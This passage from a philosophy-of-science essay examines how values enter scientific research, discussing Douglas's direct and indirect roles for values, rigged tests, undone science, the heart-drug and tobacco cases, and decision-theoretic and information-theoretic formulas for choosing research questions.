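Douglas based her rule on a distinction she introduced in a 2000 paper and developed in her 2009 book. A value has a direct role when it is itself a reason for a choice. It has an indirect role when it only helps a person decide whether her other reasons, such as the evidence, are sufficient. As examples of a direct role, Douglas gives a scientist who takes up a project because the subject interests her and one who rejects a method because it would make primates suffer. A value has an indirect role when a toxicologist, out of concern for the people who will drink a pollutant, asks for more evidence before calling it safe.

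Douglas lets contextual values play the direct role when scientists choose projects and methods and when they decide what to do with the results. She allows these values only the indirect role when scientists describe their data or judge a hypothesis. So out of concern for public health, the toxicologists may choose to study the pollutant and may lower the threshold from 1.645 to 0.5, but they may not add a point to the rats' score. Under the value-free ideal, they could not lower the threshold for that reason either.

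Wanting clean water is a reason to test the water but, as defenders of the value-free ideal also hold, it is not evidence that the water is clean. Douglas argues that if scientists treated a preference as evidence, they would be thinking wishfully, and the public would lose its reason to rely on them. When a value plays an indirect role, the evidence can still overrule it. Even the most worried toxicologist, whose threshold is 0.5, has to call the pollutant safe if the score is 0.

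Douglas is stricter about simplicity than defenders of the value-free ideal. Like Longino, she doubts that the world is always simple, so she does not let scientists accept a theory for its simplicity alone. But she accepts simplicity as a reason when it concerns how a theory fits the data.

The four philosophers discussed so far agree about choosing a problem and differ most about accepting a claim.

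| Stage | Weber | Lacey | Longino | Douglas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a problem | Values are needed to pick out what is worth studying | Values may guide the choice of topic and strategy | Values are needed, and critics may challenge them | Direct role allowed |
| Gathering evidence | Values shape the concepts, but common norms govern their use | Values may influence the strategy, and so the kinds of data | Values may affect how scientists select and describe data | Direct role in choosing a method, if the test is genuine; indirect role in describing data |
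| Accepting a claim | No practical evaluations | No social values in accepting a theory; allowed in endorsing a claim for action | Values may lie behind assumptions, which critics should examine | Indirect role only |
| Applying the result | Values set the ends, and science informs the means | Values allowed | Usefulness to people is a legitimate aim | Direct role allowed |

Longino's entries for the two middle stages are less a permission than a denial that any method can guarantee to keep values out.

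### Rigged tests

Because Douglas lets values act as reasons in the choice of method, she needs a way to condemn a sponsor that picks a method because it will produce the answer it wants. Her limit is that values must not shape research in ways that avoid a genuine test. Scientists can avoid one by giving doses too low to have any effect, or by running several trials and publishing only the successful ones. They can also use animals that do not respond to the substance, as in the oestrogen study.

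de Melo-Martín (2024), in *Concerns about Contextual Values in Science and the Legitimate/Illegitimate Distinction*, gives more detail about that case. The substance was bisphenol A, which mimics oestrogen, and the animal was a strain of rat called CD-SD (Douglas calls it a mouse). Some of the industry studies included a group of rats that received DES, a drug known to act like oestrogen. These rats did not differ from the untreated ones, which should have warned the researchers that the strain was unsuitable. They left the DES group out of their publications.

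In the threshold example, rats that can't respond would score around 0 even when the substance is harmful, so toxicologists who use the 1.645 threshold would miss the harm 95 per cent of the time. The positive results they got the other 5 per cent of the time wouldn't be evidence of harm, because a harmless substance gives a positive result just as often.

Now suppose another laboratory uses the same rats because they are cheap and it has always bred them. Thrift is also a value acting as a reason for a choice of method, and the test is just as useless. A regulator should ignore both studies, even though only the first sponsor is dishonest. The limit therefore needs to cover the design of a study as well as the motive behind it. A genuine test would probably have revealed the unwelcome result if that result were true.

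"Probably" leaves room for dispute. If a strain is half as sensitive as ordinary rats, harmful substances will give scores around 1, and toxicologists who use the 1.645 threshold will miss 74 per cent of them. This is a poor test, but it still detects some harmful substances, and a laboratory might defend it if the more sensitive animals would suffer much more. The same problem arises with the choice of question, since a sponsor that asks only whether a pollutant kills rats within a week may be confident of the answer before the study begins.

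Douglas concedes that distinguishing her two roles for values doesn't help people judge a choice of method, since both roles are legitimate there. They have to ask instead whether the researchers acted on the right values. She would praise scientists who avoid coercing human subjects and condemn those who rig a test because they care too little about discovery.

This brings her closer to Janet Kourany, who argues that sound social values, together with sound epistemic ones, should control every part of research. Douglas does not go that far. She asks what Kourany's scientists should do when the evidence strongly supports a theory that conflicts with their values. If they may reject it for that reason alone, they are engaging in wishful thinking.

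### Telling the roles apart

Elliott (2011), in *Direct and Indirect Roles for Values in Science*, finds the distinction unclear in theory and hard to enforce in practice. In some passages, Douglas appears to mean that values in the direct role concern intended consequences, while values in the indirect role concern the consequences of error. But scientists may be right about a pesticide and still cause effects that nobody expected, which are neither intended nor the result of error. Elliott also asks why scientists should consider the harm of being wrong but not the benefits of being right. He thinks the distinction would no longer matter if they had to weigh all the consequences.

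Douglas replies that the distinction is primarily logical, about whether a value helps to judge if the evidence is sufficient. Understood this way, Elliott's question need not undermine it. How bad a mistake is depends on how much worse things turn out than if the scientist had been right, so the benefits of being right already affect where she puts the threshold, though they still do not affect the rats' score.

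Enforcing the rule is harder. Elliott imagines a scientist who cares about women's welfare and accepts a theory that would improve it. She may have treated the benefit as evidence, lowered her standard of proof, or seen the evidence in a favourable light. Elliott doubts that the scientist could tell which, and if she knows the rule, she has a motive to describe her reasoning as complying with it.

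Douglas suggests watching how scientists respond to new evidence. If a scientist refuses to change her mind as the uncertainty shrinks, either she gives extreme weight to one kind of error or she is using her values in place of evidence. In both cases, Douglas says, other people should not rely on her. This check works only when somebody produces new evidence. Douglas adds that an ideal is also meant to guide a person's own reasoning, which it can do even if nobody else can inspect that reasoning.

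Uygun Tunç and Tunç argue that values in the indirect role can do everything Douglas forbids in the direct one. A sponsor's toxicologist could say he merely worries about false alarms, set the threshold at 5, and miss a harmful pollutant 99.9 per cent of the time without treating a wish as evidence. Standards can also be too lax. Uygun Tunç and Tunç cite researchers who showed that loose statistical practice could support the conclusion that hearing a Beatles song makes people younger. If Douglas sets no limit on the threshold, her rule permits such results. If she limits it by epistemic criteria alone, they argue, she has returned to the value-free ideal.

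The first half of this dilemma is a serious problem for her, but the second half does not follow. Epistemic criteria could rule out a threshold of 5, at which the test detects almost nothing, without settling the choice between 0.5 and 1.645. The choice within the permitted range would then depend on values. Uygun Tunç and Tunç would rather wait for more evidence than choose on the basis of values, which is good advice when a regulator can wait.

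### Which worries call for a test

Philosophers have proposed several other tests for separating legitimate from illegitimate influences of values. De Melo-Martín thinks these tests often fail because philosophers try to solve several problems at once with them. She distinguishes four worries: that values distort findings, that scientists impose their own values on everyone else, that the public loses trust in science, and that some values are themselves objectionable.

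According to de Melo-Martín, only distortion and imposition justify such a test, and each needs a different test. Distortion depends on how scientists use a value, since a concern for safety can bias a study as much as a desire for profit. Imposition depends on who chose the value and how. A toxicologist who lowers her threshold to protect public health obeys Douglas's rule, but she may still impose a priority that the people affected never agreed to. Citizen panels or community advisory boards could address that problem but would not prevent wishful thinking.

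De Melo-Martín argues that the worry about trust adds nothing new, because people have good reason to distrust science only when values distort it or scientists impose them. She makes a similar argument about objectionable values when they are plainly racist or sexist, since such values tend to bias research and a fair procedure would exclude them.

Where people reasonably disagree about values, de Melo-Martín thinks a test for illegitimate influence is the wrong way to resolve the dispute. In 2001 the US Fish and Wildlife Service wanted to stop irrigation from a lake in the Klamath Basin to protect two endangered fish species. The National Research Council found no sound scientific basis for the water levels the Service recommended, a finding that helped the farmers who depended on the water. If both assessments were sound, and each rested on values that people had chosen through a fair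 process, de Melo-Martín sees no illegitimate influence to remove. She thinks the two sides need to state their conflicting values openly and find a way to settle the conflict.

de Melo-Martín confines her argument to the core of research, but she notes that people also have reason to ask which values should guide the choice of topics. Her worry about imposition applies there too. Douglas's rule lets a manufacturer and the residents of a polluted town each choose questions according to what they want, provided that the tests are genuine. If a laboratory can afford only one study, the rule does not tell it whose question to take.

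## Whether the choice of questions biases what science finds

When a laboratory can fund only one study, somebody's question goes unanswered. If the same people's questions are passed over every time, accepted science may come to suit the people whose questions are studied, even though no scientist has treated a value as evidence. A defender of the value-free ideal can call this a gap in knowledge rather than a bias. Critics answer that gaps also change what scientists conclude about the questions they do study.

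### Rivals that nobody proposed

Under the traditional separation of discovery from justification, a hypothesis may come even from reading tea leaves. In *Gender and the Biological Sciences*, Okruhlik (1994) thinks this made sense while philosophers supposed that scientists compare each hypothesis directly with nature. On more recent accounts, scientists compare a hypothesis with its rivals, but only those that somebody has thought of and developed far enough to test.

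Okruhlik imagines a history of theories about female behaviour in which scientists choose the best available theory at every step. If men in a deeply sexist culture came up with all the theories, she argues, the winner will probably be the best of the sexist ones. It will look better supported with each test it passes. Every choice may be rational, and science may be improving, but nothing in the procedure removes an assumption that all the candidates share.

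One of her examples is an experiment on rhesus monkeys by a primatologist named Carpenter. He believed that dominant males kept order in a troop, so he removed them to see what would happen. He did not remove other members for comparison. Disorder in the troop would have fitted his hypothesis, but also the hypothesis that losing any familiar member disrupts a troop. Someone who had thought of the second hypothesis would have known to make the comparison.

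Another example comes from anthropology. Researchers who believed that men's hunting drove human evolution concentrated on stone tools and explained them by the needs of hunters. Later work suggested that women's gathering supplied up to 80 per cent of the diet in some so-called hunter-gatherer societies. Other researchers then proposed that women had invented much earlier tools, made of sticks and reeds, for digging and carrying. Okruhlik values this account, without claiming that it is correct, because it exposed an assumption that few people had noticed while there was no alternative.

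Laudan argued that philosophers exaggerate how far evidence leaves the choice of theory open. In principle countless theories fit any set of data, but scientists are lucky to have even two serious candidates, and in time they find good reasons to prefer one. Okruhlik replies that he has not explained why scientists have these candidates and not others that would fit the data equally well. She thinks he cannot consistently claim both that a theory's origin is irrelevant to its merit and that scientists can compare only existing theories.

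Her argument shows that a missing rival theory can change what scientists accept, but not how often this happens. *Biology and Society*, a 1998 book review, objects that her examples often involve extreme underdetermination, meaning that the evidence hardly constrains the choice of theory. Stories about prehistoric toolmakers are one example. Where evidence is plentiful, a bad theory is more likely to fail its tests even without a rival, and that failure gives scientists a reason to look for one.

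Scientists may look in the wrong place. Nineteenth-century scientists who wanted to explain women's supposedly inferior intelligence first pointed to brain size, but dropped that explanation when someone noticed that it would make elephants cleverer than people. They then tried brain size relative to body size, which favoured women, and rejected that too. They turned next to the frontal lobes, and later to the parietal lobes. They gave up one hypothesis after another but kept the assumption that women were less intelligent by nature.

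Dellsén argues in *The Epistemic Impact of Theorizing* that a bias in which theories scientists generate implies a bias in how they evaluate them. A scientist who thinks of a new theory learns something about what could be true, which should affect her confidence in the old theories. The maize researchers were overconfident because they had never considered mixed fields. The argument applies mainly to explanations. If the question is whether a pollutant causes cancer, "yes" and "no" cover every possibility, so no rival is missing. The choice of research can then influence the conclusion only through the evidence and the assumptions people use to interpret it.

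### Two honest methods

In *How Values in Scientific Discovery and Pursuit Alter Theory Appraisal* (2009), Kevin Elliott and Daniel McKaughan used cases from pollution research to argue that the values behind the pursuit of a project later affect how scientists judge theories. These values influence which questions scientists ask, how they design experiments, and which hypotheses they create and investigate.

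Suppose a substance is harmful. Method X, a short, cheap test, detects the harm in 10 per cent of studies. Method Y, which follows animals throughout their lives, detects it in 60 per cent. Scientists run a hundred studies and publish them all.

| Studies carried out | Harm found with X | Harm found with Y | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 with X, 50 with Y | 5 | 30 | 35 |
| 90 with X, 10 with Y | 9 | 6 | 15 |

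Every scientist has followed her method properly and reported what she found, but funders have still cut the number of harm findings from 35 to 15 by paying mostly for X. They may not have intended this, since they could have chosen X because it costs less. Douglas's rule against rigged tests might not help, because X is a genuine test, though a weak one.

*Undone Science* (Frickel, Gibbon and colleagues, 2010) describes a similar dispute between regulators and residents near chemical plants in Louisiana. Regulators collect samples over 24 hours, every sixth day, to get a broad picture of air quality. The state's standards for these chemicals are averages over eight hours or a year. The residents used cheap devices called buckets, which take in air for a few minutes, and could sample while a plant was flaring gas or after an accident. Laboratories analysed both kinds of sample in the same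 way.

In 2001 activists reported that the air near a refinery in New Sarpy had contained 29 times the legal limit of benzene, a toxic chemical. A state official objected to comparisons of this kind, because a sample taken over minutes cannot show whether a long-term average is too high. He had a point. If benzene stood at 29 times the limit for half an hour and was absent for the rest of the day, the daily average would be

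29 × 0.5 / 24 ≈ 0.6

of the limit. The bucket and the regulators' canister could both be accurate. But the canister would be running on only one day in six, and even then its average would hide the peak.

The residents wanted to know whether such peaks were making them ill, which they could not learn from a programme designed to measure averages. After activists found high concentrations of toxic chemicals in Norco, another Louisiana town, Shell began extensive monitoring there, which also concentrated on long-term averages.

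### Research left undone

Frickel and colleagues use "undone science" to mean research that social movements or other civil groups think is worth doing but that remains unfunded, incomplete or ignored. The air-monitoring dispute is one of their four cases, which come from separate research projects.

In a case from the Great Lakes, environmental campaigners wanted regulators to presume that all chlorinated chemicals were dangerous. Regulators in the United States and Canada instead restricted individual chemicals after scientists had shown them to be harmful. The campaigners argued that nobody could test the many thousands of such chemicals and their by-products one at a time. They also complained that industry had spent a century developing chlorine products and neglected the alternatives. If industry did so, a chemist who now finds that chlorine works better than its substitutes may partly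 be measuring how much work each has received.

Groups other than companies also influence which research is left undone. At a British breast cancer charity, supporters raised money for genetic research but very few wanted a say in what scientists studied, while possible environmental causes remained marginal in the wider research effort. In interviews with 41 researchers at prestigious American universities, some said they avoided experiments on primates because they feared animal rights activists. Alcohol researchers said they had avoided trials in which alcoholics learn to drink in moderation because the idea was politically taboo.

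*Risk, innovation and ignorance production in the field of reproductive biomedicine* reports that where research into a technology's risks is missing, there is often far more industry-funded research supporting its safety. Activists can sometimes fill these gaps in research. *Persistent chemicals, persistent activism* (Ohayon, 2024) describes local groups concerned about PFAS, a family of long-lasting industrial chemicals, that worked with scientists and also produced new knowledge themselves.

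These cases are good evidence that power and money affect which studies exist, but weaker evidence that science has reached false conclusions as a result. Frickel and colleagues relied mostly on interviews and observation, and leave open how far their findings apply to other fields. A group that wants a study may also be wrong about what it would find. Showing that a gap has hidden an error requires a case in which somebody eventually did the missing research.

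### The heart drugs and industrial selection

Holman and Bruner (2017) describe such a case in *Experimentation by Industrial Selection*. In the 1970s, doctors knew that an irregular heartbeat, or arrhythmia, preceded most heart attacks. Some concluded that suppressing arrhythmia with drugs would prevent the attacks. Bernard Lown, the Harvard cardiologist who had proposed the idea, warned that the drugs might make arrhythmia worse. His group judged the drugs by whether patients survived.

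Other cardiologists, including Joel Morganroth and Roger Winkle, judged the drugs by whether they suppressed arrhythmia. That took days or weeks, while a survival study took years and cost far more. Drug companies funded these researchers and arranged for Morganroth to chair a conference on how regulators should evaluate the drugs. A speaker there called it "unreasonably expensive" to measure whether the drugs prevented deaths. When Winkle found signs of deadly side effects and began more rigorous studies, the companies cancelled his contracts.

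Suppression of arrhythmia gradually became the usual measure of whether the drugs worked, even among researchers without industry money. In 1989, a large randomised trial that finally measured survival found that the drugs greatly increased the risk of death. By one estimate, they had killed tens of thousands of people, perhaps hundreds of thousands.

The companies picked researchers who already used favourable methods, and their money helped those researchers publish more, write textbooks and sit on advisory panels. Holman and Bruner call this industrial selection, and they do not think the companies needed to corrupt anyone. Morganroth, for example, recommended the same methods before and after he received their money.

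Holman and Bruner built a computer model in which funding cannot affect anyone's judgment, to rule out the possibility that money had influenced the researchers without their noticing. It has 20 researchers and two options: no treatment, which succeeds half the time, and a drug, which succeeds 45 per cent of the time. Each researcher has her own way of measuring success, which may make either option look better or worse than it is.

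In every round, each researcher runs trials of the option she thinks is better, then updates her beliefs by Bayes' theorem, using her own results and those of colleagues she is in contact with. A company pays for extra trials by anyone whose method overstates the drug's success rate by more than a set amount, such as three percentage points. Occasionally a newcomer replaces a researcher who leaves, and learns a method from an existing researcher. The more trials a researcher runs, the more likely she is to be the teacher.

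A small calculation shows how the money works. Suppose all 20 researchers run 75 trials per round, and five of them have methods that favour the drug. A newcomer has a 25 per cent chance of learning one of those methods. If the company pays for 100 extra trials by each of the five, the chance rises to

(5 × 175) / (5 × 175 + 15 × 75) ≈ 44 per cent.

Nobody has changed her mind because of the money, but the next generation will contain more people who overrate the drug.

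In the simulations, communities with varied methods sometimes settled on the drug even without company money, and funding made this more common. When all the methods were unbiased, the company had no biased ones to select. Public funding did not solve the problem by itself, because an agency that rewarded the most productive researchers gave still more money to those the company had made productive. The community did much better when the agency ignored company-funded trials in judging applicants.

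More methods help only if somebody checks them against a better standard, as the cardiologists eventually checked suppression of arrhythmia against survival. The researchers in the model test in different ways and cannot find out whose test is sound. The finding about variety therefore may not conflict with Lacey's call for several research strategies or with Okruhlik's call for scientific communities that include people with different standpoints. Okruhlik is asking for more hypotheses, which scientists can test against one another.

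The model also depends on researchers taking each other's results at face value. A cardiologist who knew that a colleague's method made the drug look better than it was could have discounted the findings.

### True facts that mislead

Hoyningen-Huene's imagined report on a demonstration was misleading although every sentence in it was true. In *Knowledge, Human Interests, and Objectivity in Feminist Epistemology*, Elizabeth Anderson (1995) explains why such a report is biased. She argues that scientists look for significant truths, and that which truths are significant depends on the interests behind a question. An answer made up only of true statements can therefore be biased if it leaves out other truths that matter to the question.

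Suppose a town asks whether its water is safe. A manufacturer replies truthfully that the pollutant does not irritate skin, kill fish or change the taste of the water. Nobody has studied whether it causes cancer. The reply is unobjectionable as a list of facts but badly one-sided as an answer to the town. According to Anderson, evidence still decides whether each statement is true. But nobody could say that omitting cancer was serious and omitting the pollutant's colour was not without some idea of what the town cares about.

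Tobacco companies used true but selected facts on a large scale. *Agnotology* (Proctor and Schiebinger, 2008) is named after the study of how people create and maintain ignorance. In the opening chapter, Proctor distinguishes ignorance of what research has not reached yet from ignorance caused by selective attention or by a deliberate plan. The tobacco industry is his main example of a deliberate plan.

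In 1954 the tobacco companies set up a research council, later called the Council for Tobacco Research, and announced it in 448 newspapers. In the MIT Press Reader's *How Industry Weaponizes Science and Sows Doubt to Serve Their Agenda*, Proctor says the council had spent $450 million by the 1990s and supported more than 7,000 papers. Most of the money went to subjects such as virology, genetics and immunology, and researchers the council had funded later won at least ten Nobel Prizes. The work was solid, but very little of it dealt with smoking, and the companies could point to it as proof that they were studying the problem. Galison and Proctor call such work "distraction science" and say the industry's demand for more research was an effective form of denial.

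The industry also sent hundreds of thousands of doctors a newsletter with articles on nearly every possible cause of cancer except tobacco. It covered viruses, air pollution and city life, and ran a headline about lung cancer being rare in bald men. Some of these causes were real. Air pollution does contribute to lung cancer, so an accurate article about it could still help persuade a doctor that smoking was just one of many possible causes.

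In a 1966 poll, fewer than half of American adults regarded smoking as a major cause of lung cancer. The selection of research cannot fully explain this, because the companies also concealed what they knew and publicly denied that anyone had proved the danger. The tobacco case is therefore strong evidence that companies thought decoy research was worth paying for, but it does not show how much that research alone would have misled people.

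### When incomplete evidence misleads

Defenders of the value-free ideal can accept all these cases and say the ideal was never meant to prevent them. But then scientists could follow the ideal perfectly and their field could still reach a false conclusion, as sometimes happened to the researchers in Holman and Bruner's model. Defenders do better to reply that incomplete evidence is not biased evidence, and that careful readers can allow for how the evidence was selected.

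Probability theory supports the claim that incomplete evidence need not be biased. Suppose that both X and Y also give a false alarm in 5 per cent of studies of a harmless substance, and that a reader thinks harm as likely as not. If a study with X finds harm, her probability rises to 0.67, and if it finds none, it falls to 0.49. She should expect a harm finding 7.5 per cent of the time, so on average her probability will be

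0.075 × 0.67 + 0.925 × 0.49 ≈ 0.5,

which is where it started. The same holds for any test she correctly understands. A funder cannot choose a test that she should expect to push her in a particular direction.

A funder who already knows that the substance is harmful can still choose how much she will learn. Given what he knows, one study with Y will raise her probability of harm to 0.67 on average, while one with X will leave it at about 0.50. By choosing X, he can keep her uncertain, but he cannot make her confident that the substance is safe.

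Uncertainty may be enough for him. If regulators restrict a chemical only after someone has proved it harmful, as they did in the dispute over chlorine, he can keep selling it as long as nobody knows whether it is harmful. The reply therefore fails when people treat an untested substance as safe. It would also fail if a rule banned everything untested, because a rival could then keep a harmless product off the market by leaving it unstudied.

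Proctor argues that some gaps will never close, because some knowledge is lost for good. He compares expecting them to close, as a defender may, to mowing a lawn, where a person can start anywhere and the result looks much the same. Schiebinger's chapter in *Agnotology* describes how European colonisers brought home the potato and quinine, a treatment for malaria, but ignored the plants that women in the West Indies used to end pregnancies. European governments wanted larger populations. Research that is still possible may also come too late, as it did for patients who took the heart drugs.

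The reply about careful readers works well when they know how each study was done. Take the hundred studies of which 90 used X and ten used Y. If the substance were harmless, a reader would expect about five harm findings from X and at most one from Y. The studies found nine and six. The results from Y alone are

(0.6 / 0.05)⁶ × (0.4 / 0.95)⁴ ≈ 94,000

times as probable if the substance is harmful as if it is harmless. Funders reduced the number of harm findings by more than half without misleading this reader at all.

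Now consider a regulator who knows only that 15 of the 100 studies found harm. He believes that scientists use the two methods equally often, so he expects about 35 harm findings if the substance is harmful and five if it is harmless. If he treats every study as having a 35 per cent chance of detecting real harm, he will calculate

(0.35 / 0.05)¹⁵ × (0.65 / 0.95)⁸⁵ ≈ 0.047.

He will conclude that the evidence favours harmlessness by about 21 to 1. His arithmetic is correct and every study was honest, but he is wrong about which methods the researchers used.

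He could avoid the mistake by reading the studies. Discounting industry-funded studies would be less reliable, because researchers without industry funding may have adopted the same method, as some cardiologists did. But reading the studies helps only if somebody knows how good each method is. A reader also cannot fully correct for a rival explanation that nobody has proposed. She can reserve some probability for it, but she cannot calculate how well it would predict the evidence.

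In the early 1980s, a careful cardiologist could have read every paper on the heart drugs, noticed that most of them measured arrhythmia, and lowered her confidence, as Lown did. But to learn how misleading that measure was, she would have needed the survival trial that a speaker at the companies' conference had dismissed as too expensive.

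## Whether a formula can choose questions without value judgments

The survival trial of the heart drugs was expensive, but its result could change what thousands of doctors prescribed. If arithmetic alone could show in advance whether such a trial was worth the money, and could do the same for every possible study, scientists would not need contextual values to choose their questions. Weber, Lacey, Longino and Douglas would all have been wrong to concede that role to values, and defenders of the value-free ideal could extend it to the research agenda.

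### Peirce's economy of research

Charles Sanders Peirce, a philosopher and government geoscientist, proposed an early rule of this kind in 1879. According to Mapping Ignorance's *The Grand Bazaar of Wisdom (2)* (2013), he asked how much time or effort scientists should give to each of several investigations, and answered by weighing the usefulness of a more exact result against its cost.

Peirce returned to the subject in *§23. Economy of Research*, a passage from his collected papers. The more scientists know about something, the less a further improvement is worth and the more resources it takes, so at some point they should stop. If they are considering several studies, they should begin with the most rewarding and continue until another week on it would be worth no more than the first week on the next. Suppose successive weeks on study A are worth 8, 5, 3 and 2, and successive weeks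 on study B are worth 6, 4, 2 and 1. A laboratory with four weeks should spend two on each, for a total of 23, compared with 18 for four weeks on A.

Sometimes the rule works without any ranking of ends. In *§14. The Evaluation of Exactitude*, Peirce recalls a survey of the route from San Francisco to the Mission of Dolores. The surveyor added a distance he had measured with enormous precision and expense to one that a driver had guessed. Anyone who wanted the total could see that the surveyor had spent his money on the wrong part.

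But studies A and B may serve different ends, and then somebody has to say why a week on one is worth 8 and a week on the other 6. Peirce partly answers this by saying that knowledge is worth more if it saves trouble in getting other knowledge. Otherwise he equates the value of an investigation with the money "it will pay us to spend upon it", which leaves open who "us" is and what they want.

Peirce's rule qualifies the worry of Ting and colleagues about projects that take fewer resources with AI. Under the rule, astronomers *should* move such projects up the list, and they go wrong only if they neglect how useful the results would be.

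### The value of information

Decision theorists have a way to calculate numbers like Peirce's. The value of information is the expected gain in a decision from learning something before deciding. If a study would reveal the whole truth about the matter, its value is

E[max U] − max E[U],

where U is the utility of an option, meaning a number for how good its outcome would be. In the first term, the decision-maker learns the truth and then takes the best option, and we average over what the truth might be. In the second, she has to take whichever option is best on average. A real study gives a result x that is only a clue to the truth, so its value is

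E[max E[U | x]] − max E[U].

In 1967 the British statistician I. J. Good proved that this quantity is never negative. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, shows that the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson had published a closely related argument in 1931, and that Frank Ramsey had left a similar proof among his papers. Pettigrew (2024), in *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry*, sets out the conditions:

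- The evidence is free. (Gathering it must also leave unchanged the facts on which the decision depends.)
- Whatever the decision-maker learns is true, and the possible findings form a partition, so that exactly one of them is true whatever the world is like.
- She revises her probabilities by conditioning on what she learns, as in Bayes' theorem.
- She then chooses an option with the highest expected utility.

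Whatever the result, she could still make the choice she would have made without it, so having the result cannot make her expected outcome worse. Its value is above zero if she thinks it might make a different choice look better.

Good's theorem is about expected outcomes, so true evidence can still mislead you in a particular case. In Pettigrew's example, the weather is equally likely to be sunny, windy or rainy. Staying indoors is worth 8 in any weather, while going out is worth 14 in sun, 6 in wind and 1 in rain. Going out is worth 7 on average, so you stay in. If you then learn that it is not raining, you go out, expecting 10. If it is windy, you get 6, when without the evidence you would have stayed in and got 8. But a report on whether it is raining still raises your expected outcome from 8 to about 9.3, because the gain when it is sunny outweighs the loss when it is windy.

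The theorem's conditions are hard to meet. *Can free evidence be bad?* argues that it does not hold for people with imprecise beliefs or desires, and funders rarely have a precise probability that a line of research will succeed.

Even where the theorem holds, it implies only that every free study is worth having. A funder who can afford one study has to compare them, and sometimes she can do that without consulting anyone's values. For example, toxicity test X detected real harm in 10 per cent of studies and Y in 60 per cent, while both gave false alarms in 5 per cent. Someone with a result from Y could convert it into the equivalent of a result from X by rolling a 22-sided die. If Y found harm, she reports harm when the die lands on 1, 2 or 3. If Y found none, she reports harm only on a 1. Her reports will then detect real harm and give false alarms exactly as often as X does. Since rolling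 a die adds no information, Y is at least as useful as X to the manufacturer, the residents and everybody else. If the two cost the same, nobody has a reason to prefer X as a way of finding out about harm.

### Two treatments for two groups of patients

Most pairs of questions cannot be ranked this way. Suppose a health service can study only one of two treatments, each for a different group of patients. The first has a 0.5 probability of working. Giving it to patients produces a gain of 10 if it works and a loss of 6, from side effects, if it does not. The second has a 0.2 probability of working, with a gain of 12 and a loss of 4. Giving no treatment scores 0.

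Without a study, doctors should give the first treatment, because its expected utility is 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 6 = 2. With a perfect study, they would give the treatment only if it worked, for an expected utility of 0.5 × 10 = 5, so the study is worth 5 − 2 = 3. Without a study, doctors should not give the second treatment, because its expected utility is 0.2 × 12 − 0.8 × 4 = −0.8. A perfect study would raise their expected utility from 0 to 0.2 × 12 = 2.4.

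So the first question ranks higher, by 3 to 2.4. But suppose someone thinks the second group's health should count double, perhaps because its members are much sicker to begin with. The gain becomes 24 and the loss 8, so the study is worth 4.8 and the ranking reverses. Any weight above 1.25 would reverse it.

Facts can reverse the ranking too. The next table shows the value of each study if it gives the right answer only 80 or 60 per cent of the time, whether or not the treatment works.

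| Accuracy of the study | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 2, second group counted double |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3.00 | 2.40 | 4.80 |
| 80% | 1.40 | 1.28 | 2.56 |
| 60% | 0.00 | 0.16 | 0.32 |

At 60 per cent, the study of the first treatment is worthless. Even after a negative result, the probability that the treatment works would be 0.4, and doctors should keep using it at any probability above 0.375. Few people would see this without doing the calculation, and the conclusion doesn't depend on whose health counts for more.

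Choosing the formula's weights takes a moral judgment even if the weights are all equal. A defender of the formula could propose that the health service measure every outcome in years of healthy life and count each year equally, whoever gets it. This is a reasonable policy, and many people would support it because they think patients' lives matter equally. Someone who wants to put the sickest first disagrees with them about ethics, not about the treatments.

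The formula also assigns a value of information close to zero to research on the early universe, because hardly any practical decision depends on what cosmologists find. A rule that ranked all of science this way would shut down most pure research.

### Counting bits

This gap suggests a different rule, which is to forget about decisions and ask which study would teach us most. In 1956 the British statistician Dennis Lindley proposed a measure for experiments whose object is "not to reach decisions but rather to gain knowledge about the world". He used Claude Shannon's measure of uncertainty, called entropy. If the possible answers to a question have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, its entropy in bits is

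H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ.

A study's expected information gain is how much we expect it to reduce the entropy. A perfect study reduces the entropy to zero, so studying the first treatment yields 1 bit and studying the second yields 0.72 bits. The first question again ranks higher, this time without anyone having said whose health matters.

Rules like Lindley's work well once somebody has posed a question. Suppose biologists think that one of four genes, all equally likely, is responsible for a reaction in yeast. An experiment that separates two of the genes from the other two yields 1 bit of information. One that separates a single gene from the other three yields 0.81, so the first is better, whatever the biologists' politics. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) describes a robot called Adam that chose and ran its own experiments to discriminate among hypotheses about yeast genes,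 then revised the hypotheses' probabilities. But the people who built Adam had decided that it would study yeast genes. King thinks that human scientists are still better than AI systems at telling important questions from merely tractable ones.

Between questions, the rule goes wrong quickly. A fair coin that someone is about to toss also has an entropy of 1 bit. By Lindley's measure, watching it land would teach us as much as learning whether the first treatment works, and more than learning whether the second does. (Designers who reward an AI system for finding surprises meet the same difficulty.)

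The number of bits also depends on how finely we divide the answers. The second treatment has a 0.8 probability of failing. If a researcher counts four equally likely reasons for failure as separate answers, she has five possible answers, including success, each with a probability of 0.2. A study that identified the right one would yield 2.32 bits, more than twice as much as the first question. A researcher who preferred the first treatment could subdivide its failures in the same way. Either could keep subdividing as long as she could think of distinctions, and the formula contains no rule for which distinctions are worth drawing.

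Specialists in the design of experiments deal with this by choosing which quantities they want to learn about. *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design* (2023) sets apart "nuisance parameters", which researchers need in their model but do not want to learn about, such as the exact sensitivity of an instrument. This sensible step requires somebody to decide what is interesting before the calculation starts.

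Even for a fixed target, Lindley's measure has competitors. Ginebra (2007), in *On the Measure of the Information in a Statistical Experiment*, finds no universal agreement on what counts as a valid measure. According to *Optimal experimental design* (2024), Lindley did not base his criterion on decision theory, but José Bernardo gave it a decision-theoretic justification in 1979. Expected information gain is the value of information for someone whose utility is the logarithm of the probability she gave to the true answer, which is only one way of scoring beliefs, as *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) explains. Lindley's rule therefore still relies on a utility, though an epistemic rather than a practical one.

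### Accuracy and importance

Epistemic utility is philosophers' term for a numerical score of how good a state of belief is. It usually measures accuracy, often by the squared error. If you think a statement is 70 per cent likely and it is true, your error is (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09. If it is false, your error is 0.7² = 0.49.

For a yes-or-no question with probability p, the error you expect before the study is

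p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p),

and a perfect study reduces it to zero. The expected gain in accuracy is thus 0.25 for the first treatment and 0.16 for the second. The philosopher Graham Oddie proved an epistemic counterpart of Good's theorem in 1997. It applies to any strictly proper score, meaning one by which people always expect their own probabilities to do better than any others they could adopt. Under such a score, evidence that meets Good's conditions never lowers a person's expected accuracy.

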